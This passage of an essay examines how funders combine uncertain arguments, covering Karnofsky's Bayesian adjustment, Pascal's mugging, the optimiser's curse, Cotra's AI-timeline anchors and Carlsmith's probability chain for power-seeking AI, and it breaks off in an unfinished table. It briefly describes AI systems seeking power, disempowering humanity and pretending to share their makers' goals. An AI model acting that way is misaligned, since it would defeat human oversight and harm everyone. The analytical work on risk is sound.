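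If the argument's u equals e, its weight is 1/e², and the combined estimate becomes:

(1 + e/e²) ÷ (1 + 1/e²) = (e² + e) ÷ (e² + 1)

| Claim (e) | Result if u stays at 1 | Result if u = √e | Result if u = e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.41 | 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | just under 2 | 1.000001 |

In the last column, the result peaks at about 1.21 when the claim is about 2.41, then falls back towards 1, so beyond the peak the adviser weakens the case by claiming more. The limit therefore comes from assuming that uncertainty grows fast enough with the claim. If u grew only with the cube root of e, a claim of a million would bring the result to about 101, and larger claims would raise it without limit.

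Karnofsky had defended this assumption three years earlier, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord doubted that u should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested using half the claim or the square root of the claim. Karnofsky replied that for back-of-the-envelope estimates, the chance that the right answer is zero or less should stay the same however large the claim is. With normal distributions, this requires u to rise in proportion to e. When u equals e, that chance is about 16%.

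His reply is a good objection to setting u to the square root of e. A claim of 100 would then have a u of 10, which puts zero ten standard deviations away, so the funder would be practically certain that a rough guess had some merit just because it was large. The reply does not rule out Ord's other suggestion, setting u to half of e. The chance that the true value is zero or less then stays at about 2%, and the combined estimate peaks at 1.62.

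More evidence also raises the peak. Four independent arguments for the same value e, each with a u equal to e, have the same effect as one argument with half the uncertainty, so they can also bring the funder's estimate to 1.62. A hundred of them could bring it to about 5.5. But the arguments have to be independent, and Karnofsky thought that different cost estimates for a charity usually aren't, because they tend to rely on the same data and simplifications.

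### How surprised the funder should be by large numbers

The choice of prior also matters, because a normal prior makes very high values almost impossible from the start. The chance of a value more than four standard deviations above the average is about one in 30,000. Carl Shulman, who also commented on the 2011 post, objected that no conceivable evidence could then convince someone that a charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, because a mistake or a hoax would always be a more likely explanation. Yet experiments and government statistics suggest that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones.

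Shulman also argued that the normal prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity has a long and populous future, then tracking dangerous asteroids is enormously cost-effective. The prior rules out enormous cost-effectiveness, so humanity must be heading for extinction or stagnation. He thought nobody should be able to predict humanity's future from an opinion about how cost-effective charities are.

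In the 2014 note, Karnofsky explains that his prior is about expected values, not outcomes. A naive investor who makes 100 investments may see huge gains on several of them, even though every one was a bad bet when she made it. This is a fair answer to examples of spectacular success that few people could have predicted, but not to the example of vaccination, because donors can see the evidence of its low cost before they give.

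He replied to Shulman at the time that a funder could do the calculation on a logarithmic scale, with u measured in factors of ten. This makes the prior much more reasonable but the limit harder to obtain. Suppose the funder's prior is centred on 1 unit of good, with a u of one factor of ten, and the adviser claims a million units, or six factors of ten. If the adviser's argument could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way, its u is also one. The formula then gives the midpoint of zero and six, which is three factors of ten, or a median estimate of 1,000 units. A claim of a trillion units would give a median estimate of a million. The argument's u would have to be six factors of ten to bring the first estimate down to about 1.5 units.

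This version suits the funder in the AI example, whose advisers' credences differ by more than a factor of 100. Suppose the research programme looks 100 times as good as an ordinary grant, but she could easily be wrong by a factor of about 30 either way. With the same prior, the programme comes out at about four times as good as an ordinary grant. If an adviser persuaded her that the stakes were ten times larger, that would rise to about eight times. If instead research cut her likely error to a factor of about six, it would rise to about 19 times. On these figures, making the argument more robust raises the programme's estimated value more than making the claim ten times larger.

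### Pascal's mugging and two ways to pool models

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a huge number of people if his victim doesn't pay. She might reason that even if she is 99.99% sure he is lying, she must still count 0.01% of the harm. He can offset any further scepticism by threatening a larger number of people.

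Karnofsky answered this with the formula in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He assumed a prior centred on zero with a u of 1, and a threat of size X with a u of X. The combined estimate is X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X. A threat of size 1,000 therefore counts for about 0.001, and a threat of a million for about 0.000001. By the victim's original reasoning, the same threats would count for 0.1 and 100.

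These two calculations pool the models in different ways. The victim takes a probability-weighted average, multiplying each model's estimate by her credence that the model is correct and adding the results. Nick Beckstead asked in the comments on GiveWell's blog why Karnofsky had not used this method. If the funder uses it with 99% credence in a model that gives 1 and 1% credence in a model that gives 1,000,000, the second model contributes 10,000 to a total of almost 10,001. The formula, with a u as large as the claim, gave 1.000001.

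In his worked example, Karnofsky pools models by taking the geometric mean of their distributions. For each possible value, he multiplies the models' probability densities, takes the square root for two models or the cube root for three, and rescales so the total probability is 1. For normal distributions, this gives the same combined estimate as the formula. A value stays plausible only if every model gives it some probability, whereas in a weighted average of the distributions, one model is enough.

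Karnofsky replied to Beckstead that the weighted average is right when the models are accounts of the world and only one can be true. He thought people more often have several overlapping ways of looking at the same question, and that an average leaves out what they know about how reliable each one is.

The mugging is an awkward case for this distinction, because "he has magic powers" and "he doesn't" are rival hypotheses. Karnofsky's best answer is that the victim's 0.01% estimate is very shaky. He would gladly pay $1 for a robust 10 in N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but he would not pay a stranger who only claims to offer this. The lives have the same value in both cases, so he thinks a limit on how much they can count would not explain the difference.

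Someone who prefers averaging can also refuse to pay the stranger, provided her credence falls fast enough as the threat grows. If she gives a threat against N people a credence of 0.1/N, the expected number of people harmed is 0.1, however large N is. Both she and Karnofsky have to assume something about how credence changes with the size of the claim. Karnofsky prefers his version because he doesn't have to choose a tiny probability in advance, though he accepts that his method also implies very low probabilities for some claims.

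Karnofsky is more persuasive about a mistake people make when they try to be modest. Someone who hears that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives may feel unable to give the claim a probability below one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴⁴ expected lives saved, so she starts out confused and ends up certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. She also can't give every strange claim a probability of at least one in a million, because more than a million of them may be mutually exclusive, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. He would treat the 10⁴⁴ estimate as almost uninformative and expect the donation to do about as much good as an ordinary one.

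He did not think this ruled out giving to prevent human extinction, which he had long considered a promising cause. MIRI asked him to add to the note that it believes it is working on a high-probability risk.

### When the models clash

Beckstead's sharpest objection used two precise models. The first gives 1,000 with a u of 10, and the second gives 10,000 with a u of 100. The combined estimate is:

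(1,000/100 + 10,000/10,000) ÷ (1/100 + 1/10,000) ≈ 1,089

Beckstead thought the second model should dominate, since under that model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Karnofsky defended the answer, arguing that the first model's estimate is far less uncertain. He suspected the case looks odd because the two distributions barely overlap.

Beckstead seems right that something has gone wrong, because 1,089 is about nine standard deviations above the first estimate and 89 below the second, which makes it extremely unlikely under both models. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that when two models with narrow error ranges disagree this much, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to be in the middle. The funder should therefore increase at least one u, but the formula doesn't determine which. Adding an error of 5,000 to the first model only gives a result close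 to 10,000, adding it to the second only gives one close to 1,000, and adding it to both gives about 5,500.

Much smaller differences in u can also matter. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) describes a reanalysis of how much clean water reduces child deaths, which combined direct evidence on deaths with indirect evidence. For one programme, the reanalysis gave the indirect model three-quarters of the weight because its variance was lower, which left the estimated benefit about 20% below GiveWell's. Under the formula, a model gets three-quarters of the weight when the other model's u is 1.7 times as large.

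Cotton-Barratt also worried about models that are nearly the same. Suppose that model A gives 10 and model B gives 1, with equal uncertainty, so the combined estimate is 5.5. If someone adds a slight variation on A that also gives 10, the estimate rises to 7, though the funder has learned almost nothing. Karnofsky agreed that the funder should keep track of how independent the models are. Another commenter, Colin Rust, gave a more general formula that uses the correlations between the models' errors. If the errors of A and its variation have a correlation of 0.9, his formula gives about 5.6, which is much more sensible. But the funder would need to know the correlation, and it's hard to see how she could measure it for arguments such as "experts are unconcerned" and "this resembles past false alarms".

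The geometric mean has its own problem with fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values keep a fair amount of probability. Cotton-Barratt showed that pooling such a distribution with a nearly flat one in this way can change it substantially, contrary to what Karnofsky had claimed in his note. Suppose the density in the funder's prior falls a hundredfold whenever the value rises tenfold. Pooling it with a completely flat model means taking the square root, so the density now falls only tenfold. Very large values become much more plausible, and the mean can rise without limit, even though the flat model contained no information. Steinhardt, who had designed the calculation, agreed and explained that he and Karnofsky had first multiplied the distributions without taking a root, and had forgotten to revise that paragraph of the note after they changed method.

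### Alice's $1,000

Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) concerns Alice, whose friend Bob wants her to put $1,000 into his plan for a smartphone operating system. Alice has three models:

1. Bob has perhaps a one-in-10,000 chance of building a company worth $20 billion, which would make her stake worth $20,000 on average. She could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand either way.
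2. Investors like her tend to make modest gains, which suggests $1,454 after five years.
3. Two friends whom Bob has also approached are doubtful, which suggests $500.

The geometric mean of the three distributions gives $960. Karnofsky then raises the first model's estimate to 10⁵⁰ dollars but also makes it far more uncertain, and the result falls slightly, to $896. When he instead makes the first model more robust, with an 80% chance that the right figure is at least $10,000, the result rises to $6,569.

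Cotton-Barratt noticed that these results were medians, although Karnofsky had presented the example as a calculation of expected value, which is a mean. The median and mean of a fat-tailed distribution can differ greatly. Karnofsky added a disclaimer to the note and published both sets of figures.

| Version of the first model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $961 | $5,289 |
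| Wildly more optimistic and more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt thought the optimistic version had more than doubled the mean, but he seems to have misread the list, since it was the robust version that did so. Karnofsky was right that his main point holds for means as well as medians in this example, but the choice between them still matters to Alice. The original median is slightly less than the $1,000 she would put in, while the mean is more than five times as much. If she wants the highest expected return, she should use the mean and invest. The gap is even larger in the first model, whose distribution has a mean of about $156 billion, not the $20,000 that Karnofsky called its expected value.

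### The optimiser's curse

The optimiser's curse gives a funder another reason to distrust high estimates, even when she has made no systematic mistake. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are all worth zero. Her estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, she will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the figure would be about 2.5. The problem is smaller when the options differ in value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to the paper, because luck then has less effect on which option gets the highest estimate.

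Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the true values of three options vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will average about 1.2, but that option's true value will average only about 0.6. Combining the prior and the estimate with equal weight halves the estimate to 0.6 and removes the expected disappointment.

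If every estimate is equally uncertain, this correction halves them all and leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some estimates are more uncertain than others. With the same prior, an estimate of 3 with a u of 1 becomes 1.5, while an estimate of 5 with a u of 3 becomes only 0.5. The optimiser's curse therefore supports marking down uncertain estimates more heavily, but it doesn't show that there should be a ceiling.

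Noah Haber, a winner of a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed a simpler correction. GiveWell would rank programmes by the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness, the figure each programme has an 80% chance of exceeding. Salisbury explains that GiveWell rejected this because it already marks down its estimates, so the rule would correct for the same problem twice. Haber's rule would not guarantee a ceiling either. If u equals e, the 20th percentile of a normal distribution is about 0.16e, which keeps rising as the claim grows.

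Somebody has to supply the numbers for all of these corrections. When there are many similar options, a statistician can estimate the prior from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which works this way. If the estimates vary more than their errors can explain, the rest of the variation reflects how much the options really differ. An AI safety funder can't do this reliably, because she doesn't know how large the errors in her estimates are.

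Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that a Bayesian correction in such cases still relies on guesswork, because a funder who started with a guess about the value of a grant now has to guess the prior and the uncertainty as well. It adds that if Karnofsky had a prior in his head, he could draw it and do the calculation, even if the prior was poorly justified. Since Karnofsky says that people can rarely do this reasonably, the critic suspects that he is just using good judgement and calling it Bayesian.

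One of Karnofsky's own examples illustrates the problem. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars, so that a few glowing reviews couldn't put an obscure beer at the top. Suppose one beer has five five-star reviews and another has 200 reviews averaging 4.2. With ten imaginary reviews added to each, the second beer ranks higher, by 4.17 to 4.11. With only one added, the first ranks higher, by 4.78 to 4.20. Karnofsky noted that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten. BeerAdvocate could at least calculate its average rating, whereas a funder doesn't know how much good an average grant does, or whether to compare an AI grant with other AI grants, other research or charity in general.

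Karnofsky has a partial answer. If an estimate is so uncertain that its distribution is nearly flat, the combined estimate will be close to the amount of good an average grant does, whatever that is. The funder can then conclude, without knowing that average, that the grant is probably not extraordinary compared with the alternatives. This works for the mugger and for the 10⁵⁰ lives. It helps much less with AI safety, where the estimates are uncertain but still informative, and where the answer depends on whether she could be wrong by a factor of six or 30.

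The critic advises looking at a grant through several models, asking experts who think differently, and favouring projects with observable results. Most of this advice is cluster thinking without the formula. Karnofsky might not object, since he told Cotton-Barratt that he considered the formal model very poorly suited to actual decisions.

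## How Open Philanthropy combined arguments in its AI forecasts

Open Philanthropy studied the beliefs behind its giving to try to get better numbers for its decisions. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky describes its researchers' 2017 work on whether releasing prisoners raises crime and whether hens do better outside cages. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, he announced a "worldview investigations" function. Its staff would pick debatable views that strongly influenced the choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and write the arguments up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that there was a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He said it would be a major benefit if this work changed the organisation's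 own views.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined in 2019 and later led the team, recalls its subject as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the team wanted thoughtful people to be able to follow its reasoning without trusting the staff, and either accept it or show where it went wrong. The team took GiveWell's public write-ups on bednets as its model. It knew most people would never read so much, but thought some could at least spot-check it. Two of its reports, one on "soon" and one on "bad", combine uncertain arguments in quite different ways.

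### A weighted mixture: biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted her report on biological anchors in September 2020. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the report's numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet represent the organisation's institutional view.

Cotra's model has two parts. The first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. The second forecasts when a developer could afford that much, given better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. For the first part, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation had "trained" it. She counted this in six ways, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised in 2022. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

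| Anchor | What training would require | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
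| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Reserve | Much more than the anchors suggest | none given | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped. The weights in the table come from *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* by Hobbhahn (2022), who adapted Cotra's code. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, probably because it swapped the two weights.

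For each year, the model adds up the probability that a developer could afford the required computation. In 2020, the total was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Changing a single weight moves the median date by a few years. A reader who thinks the 10% reserve is too pessimistic could divide it among the anchors in proportion to their weights. The reserve contributed nothing to the chance of transformative AI before 2050, so that chance would rise from 47% to 47/0.9, or about 52%, and the median would move to about 2049. Moving the evolution anchor's 10% to the lifetime anchor instead would have a larger effect, because on Cotra's assumptions a developer could easily afford the lifetime anchor's computation by the 2040s but could not come close to affording the evolution anchor's. The chance before 2050 would rise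 from 47% to about 57%, and the median would move to about 2046.

The model averages the anchors, but its main result is a median, which limits how much any one anchor can affect it. If Cotra had put the evolution anchor at 10⁵¹ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, the median would not have moved, because that anchor was already out of reach and had only 10% of the weight. But the evolution anchor alone would raise the mean requirement to at least 10⁴⁰ FLOP (one-tenth of 10⁴¹), more than 100,000 times the medium-horizon figure.

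This protection differs from the limit in cluster thinking. Cotra weighted each anchor by her credence that it describes the first affordable transformative system, not by how robust the anchor was. The protection also applies only to the forecast. A funder who multiplies the resulting probability by the number of lives at stake is making an ordinary expected-value calculation, in which a 5% chance of very early AI can determine the decision.

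### Rival hypotheses or repeated measurements?

David Roodman, another Open Philanthropy researcher, objected to the averaging when he reviewed a draft in April 2020. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes his argument that the frameworks contradict one another but all estimate the same quantity, so in principle Cotra should multiply their distributions, as Karnofsky did in his example about Alice. Roodman knew that multiplying can produce an answer in a range where none of the frameworks puts much probability. For example, if the lifetime and evolution anchors were equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, multiplying them would give a centre of about 3 × 10³⁴, roughly three million times the lifetime anchor's figure and one three-millionth of the evolution anchor's. In practice, he advised looking for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, and he came to favour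 a single framework that treated evolution and individual learning as two levels of training.

Readers of *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* replied that the anchors are competing hypotheses. They argued that the first transformative system cannot need both a short and a long horizon, so a forecaster should assign each possibility a probability and take a weighted average. The readers seem right about the three horizons, which meet Karnofsky's condition for using a weighted average.

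Rival hypotheses can have linked errors, though they don't have to be independent as separate pieces of evidence do. Five of the six anchors use an estimate of how fast the brain computes. All six use the same forecast of what developers could afford. That forecast used single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms would improve, while the anchors had wide distributions. A mistake in the forecast would shift every anchor's date in the same direction, and changing the anchors' weights could not correct it.

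Another reader, reviewing Cotra's draft, thought people should not "foxily aggregate" her model with others at all. In this reader's view, someone who expects data to be the bottleneck should put that into the model and derive a date from it, instead of averaging the model's date with one from economic trends. This keeps the reasoning in one place where others can check it, but everyone who follows the advice then shares the model's mistakes, the danger cluster thinking is meant to reduce.

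### A chain: power-seeking AI

Carlsmith released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) as a public report in April 2021. It assigns a probability to each premise of a complete argument for catastrophe by 2070, assuming that the earlier premises are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what gaining power would involve.

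| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
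| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. An increase of that size can come from moderate changes to the probabilities of several premises. If the first five figures rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product doubles to 10.4%.

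The chain is a clear example of sequence thinking. Multiplying six probabilities gives a small result, which can look like caution, but nothing limits the expected harm calculated from it. If such a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a 5% chance of it means 400 million expected deaths, and raising the probability of any one premise from 40% to 80% doubles that figure.

The premises are not independent, and they do not need to be, provided that each probability really takes the earlier premises into account. Suppose two premises each look 50% likely, but both depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. With hard and easy equally likely, the chance that both premises are true is:

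0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%

The second premise has a probability of 82% given the first, so multiplying 50% by 50% gives a joint probability of 25%, which is too low. Carlsmith's method allows for this dependence between premises, but a forecaster using it has to imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened and judge the fifth from there. A forecaster who keeps thinking about today's world will set the later figures too low.

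The total can also depend on how finely an author divides the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, lists a separate precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training. A forecaster who added this step at 80% and forgot to raise the other probabilities would lower Carlsmith's 5% to 4%. Carlsmith also notes that AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways, which his 5% leaves out. Including them would raise the total.

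### Paying for disagreement

In March 2023 the organisation offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked two questions:

1. What is the probability that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 1 January 2043?
2. If someone develops AGI by 2070, what is the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it?

The judges were an anonymous panel of staff from Open Philanthropy's global health and longtermist teams. Their answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. An essay could inform a judge by moving their central estimate, changing the shape of their probability distribution, or clarifying a concept or crux enough to show what research would be useful. Considerations that changed a judge's beliefs counted for two-thirds of the score, and clarification counted for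 one-third.

The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners:

- **$50,000 each:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable and escape control.
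- **$37,500 each:** David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its makers' goals, below 1% by default. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from reference classes of past events.
- **$25,000 each:** Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects estimates of AI risk.

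Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI.

Readers asked how much the essays had changed the judges' views. Schukraft replied under *Announcing the Winners* that he would not interpret the essays as having moved those views "a ton". He added that the organisation had no single view, and that the contest had looked for challenges, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the staff. Another reader, using the terms of the contest's rules, asked which arguments had changed anyone's estimate or distribution, but Schukraft gave no figures. One critic of the essay on markets stood by his rebuttal and could not tell what the judges had seen in the essay.

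The judges may have been right to change their views so little, since a good challenge can still be wrong. But the contest scored essays mainly on whether they changed beliefs, so the organizers could easily have recorded each judge's credences before and after reading. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the judges weighed the challenges and found them weak or were never likely to change their minds.

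### How the forecasts have aged

Cotra changed her own forecast sooner. In 2020 she had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised this to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough to set off very rapid progress, whereas she had earlier pictured AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially science. This change also made short training horizons more plausible. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, some benchmarks had fallen faster than forecasters predicted, and she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

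She acknowledged that a large revision might make her earlier views look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to move slowly. Most of her friends expected AI soon, which pushed her the other way, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late but very rarely that they were too early. In theory, the revision should have moved money towards AI, but she wrote that Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on it and was short of capacity to find and assess grants.

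The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) and concluded that the strange-looking anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the central one barely changes the date. The large error was in the forecast of growth in effective computation, which all the anchors shared. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the rate was later measured at about 200%. Cotra also made smaller errors in the same direction, and effective computation grew about 10.7 times a year instead of the forecast 3.6.

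OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If training compute grew 3.6 times a year from there, it would reach the lifetime anchor in about nine years, the medium-horizon anchor in about 21 and the evolution anchor in about 32. At 10.7 times a year, it would take about five, 11 and 17 years. Cotra's own dates were later than these because she expected growth to slow once spending reached a ceiling. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 successor to her model, by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, its median moved from 2043 to 2030, though nobody yet knows whether the new date is right either.

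Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. This caution was sensible, but it made the error worse. Karnofsky expected that correcting the errors in a speculative argument would usually bring people back towards normal expectations, but here the correction moved them further away.

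Publishing the model helped other people find its weak point. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. The blogger Nostalgebraist drew attention to that admission, and in 2022 Hobbhahn assumed faster progress and objected that the model used fixed values for such important rates. His best guess for the median was 2036, though he had changed several inputs at once. But a user can also adjust the inputs until the model gives the date they already believed. One critic made this complaint about a user who had arrived at about 2030. The user replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round.

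Cotra later commented that her median had moved to about 2031 or 2032, although for a weaker milestone than transformative AI. Her 2020 model had put the chance of transformative AI by then at about 10%. Carlsmith, who left for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misaligned AI than is typical there. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had accepted most criticisms of Cotra's model and valued it for giving rough bounds on the date. Even rough bounds required treating the model's shared inputs as uncertain. Assigning a one-in-four chance to the faster growth rate would have raised the model's probability of transformative AI being affordable by 2031 from about 9% to about 19%.

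## Does limiting weight favour the status quo?

Ajeya Cotra's caution about algorithmic progress made her forecast worse, and critics of cluster thinking suspect that caution can also make decisions worse. Arguments for doing something unusual about AI are usually more speculative than arguments for carrying on as before, so a funder who limits the weight of speculative arguments may turn down most unusual proposals, including the few that matter most.

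### When the universe gets bigger

Robert Wiblin, later the host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, made this charge in the comments under Karnofsky's 2014 post on the GiveWell blog. In his example, Charity A makes space colonisation more likely, while Charity B helps people but has no expected effect on colonisation. At first, everyone believes the solar system is all there is. Charity A gets the top mark for possible impact, five out of five, but loses to Charity B once the funder weighs everything else. Then astronomers discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe about 10²² times larger than anyone thought. Charity A's mark can't rise any further, so Charity B still wins by about the same margin.

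The example was close to GiveWell's practice. Karnofsky had written in the post that GiveWell rated its options on several criteria, using something like a scale from one ("poor") to five ("excellent").

Wiblin guessed that people who use cluster thinking are right more often but lose a lot when they are wrong, because its failures are concentrated where the stakes are highest. Suppose a funder makes 100 choices between a safe grant, which always does 1 unit of good, and a speculative grant, which does 1,000 units in one case and nothing in the other 99. She can't tell beforehand which case is which. If she always picks the safe grant, she chooses correctly 99 times but does only 100 units of good in total, whereas always picking the speculative grant would do 1,000 units despite being the wrong choice 99 times.

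Karnofsky replied that he wouldn't necessarily call the unchanged verdict a mistake, since someone trying to maximise expected value could rationally react the same way. He also denied that cluster thinking sacrifices a better average result for a better typical one. With examples such as the drunk person about to jump, he had meant to show that sequence thinking can lead to clearly irrational choices, not just ones that are wrong most of the time.

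His reply is convincing when the large number is in doubt. The 100 choices favour speculation only because the funder knows how often such grants succeed and how much good they do. If she had only an adviser's word for the 1,000 units, the real figure might be 10, in which case playing safe would be better. In Wiblin's example, however, the new fact is well established. The doubt is about whether Charity A affects colonisation at all, and learning that the universe is larger doesn't resolve it. The funder can reasonably respond by much less than a factor of 10²², but a five-point scale prevents her from responding at all, even if Charity A's effect were well established. Karnofsky's rule would let a robust argument count for more as the stakes rise, so the problem here is mainly the scale.

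Wiblin also stipulated that Charity B has no effect on colonisation, which is true of few real charities. In GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), Karnofsky argues that ordinary good work has often shaped the distant future in ways nobody foresaw, as many small contributions to economic growth did. Suppose Charity A raises the chance of colonisation by one in a billion, and Charity B raises it by one in 100 billion by making people healthier and richer. The discovery multiplies both benefits by 10²², so Charity A's benefit is still 100 times Charity B's.

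Carl Shulman made a similar point in a comment on the 2014 post. He thought that enormous gaps between causes often appear because people count future generations for one cause but not the other. If people made the most ambitious plausible case for each, he didn't expect the leading causes to be ten orders of magnitude apart. Karnofsky agreed that the gap would shrink but found it hard to say how far, because the indirect effects of bednets are also guesswork. A funder who follows Shulman's advice still has to decide how much weight to give an uncertain 100-to-one advantage, but that is much easier than deciding how much to give an advantage of 10²².

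### The meltdown and the awkward meeting

In Nick Beckstead's example, refusing to do something would be rude but might prevent a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky answered that a reason can be certain but trivial.

This works when the only opposing reasons are the three Beckstead gave. Suppose the funder limits the fear of a meltdown to 5 points and gives 1 point each to "it would be weird", "it would be rude" and "it would break company policy". She refuses, by 5 points to 3. But a colleague could add that refusing would delay the meeting, annoy a client and look disloyal. The reasons against refusing would then total 6 points, and she would no longer refuse, even though she had no new evidence about the reactor. A funder who limits the weight of one large argument therefore also needs some protection against many small ones. Most of these six reasons amount to "people will be annoyed", and she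 should count that only once.

Karnofsky also kept the principle that a sufficiently uncertain perspective can't decide the matter, however important it would be if correct. Under his method, Beckstead should be polite if the fear of a meltdown is uncertain enough. Karnofsky accepted this because without the principle a few doubtful numbers could again determine every decision.

The principle is easier to accept when acting on the uncertain argument would require a large sacrifice. Refusing would mean only an embarrassing afternoon for Beckstead, and telephoning an engineer would be even less trouble. The call would either make the argument more robust or refute it. Similarly, a funder who isn't ready to give millions of dollars to AI safety because of a speculative argument can still pay someone to find out whether the argument is any good.

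### A limit on uncertainty and a preference for the normal

The weight limit does not itself favour existing practice. If a foundation has funded speculative AI research for ten years and an adviser proposes that it buy bednets instead, the limit favours the change, because the case for bednets is more robust.

The pull towards convention comes from regression to normality, the practice of requiring more support for stranger conclusions. Karnofsky's post says this often accompanies cluster thinking but isn't a necessary part of it. When a commenter asked for an example of cluster thinking without expert opinion, Karnofsky described predicting a baseball game. A fan might expect a team to win because it wins most of its games, its opponents lose most of theirs, its starting pitcher has a winning record and it is playing at home. These are four "outside views", judgements based on how similar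 cases have gone, and none of them depends on other people's opinions.

A funder who does count conventional opinion can change her verdict on AI without hearing a new argument. The scores below are invented.

| Perspective | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
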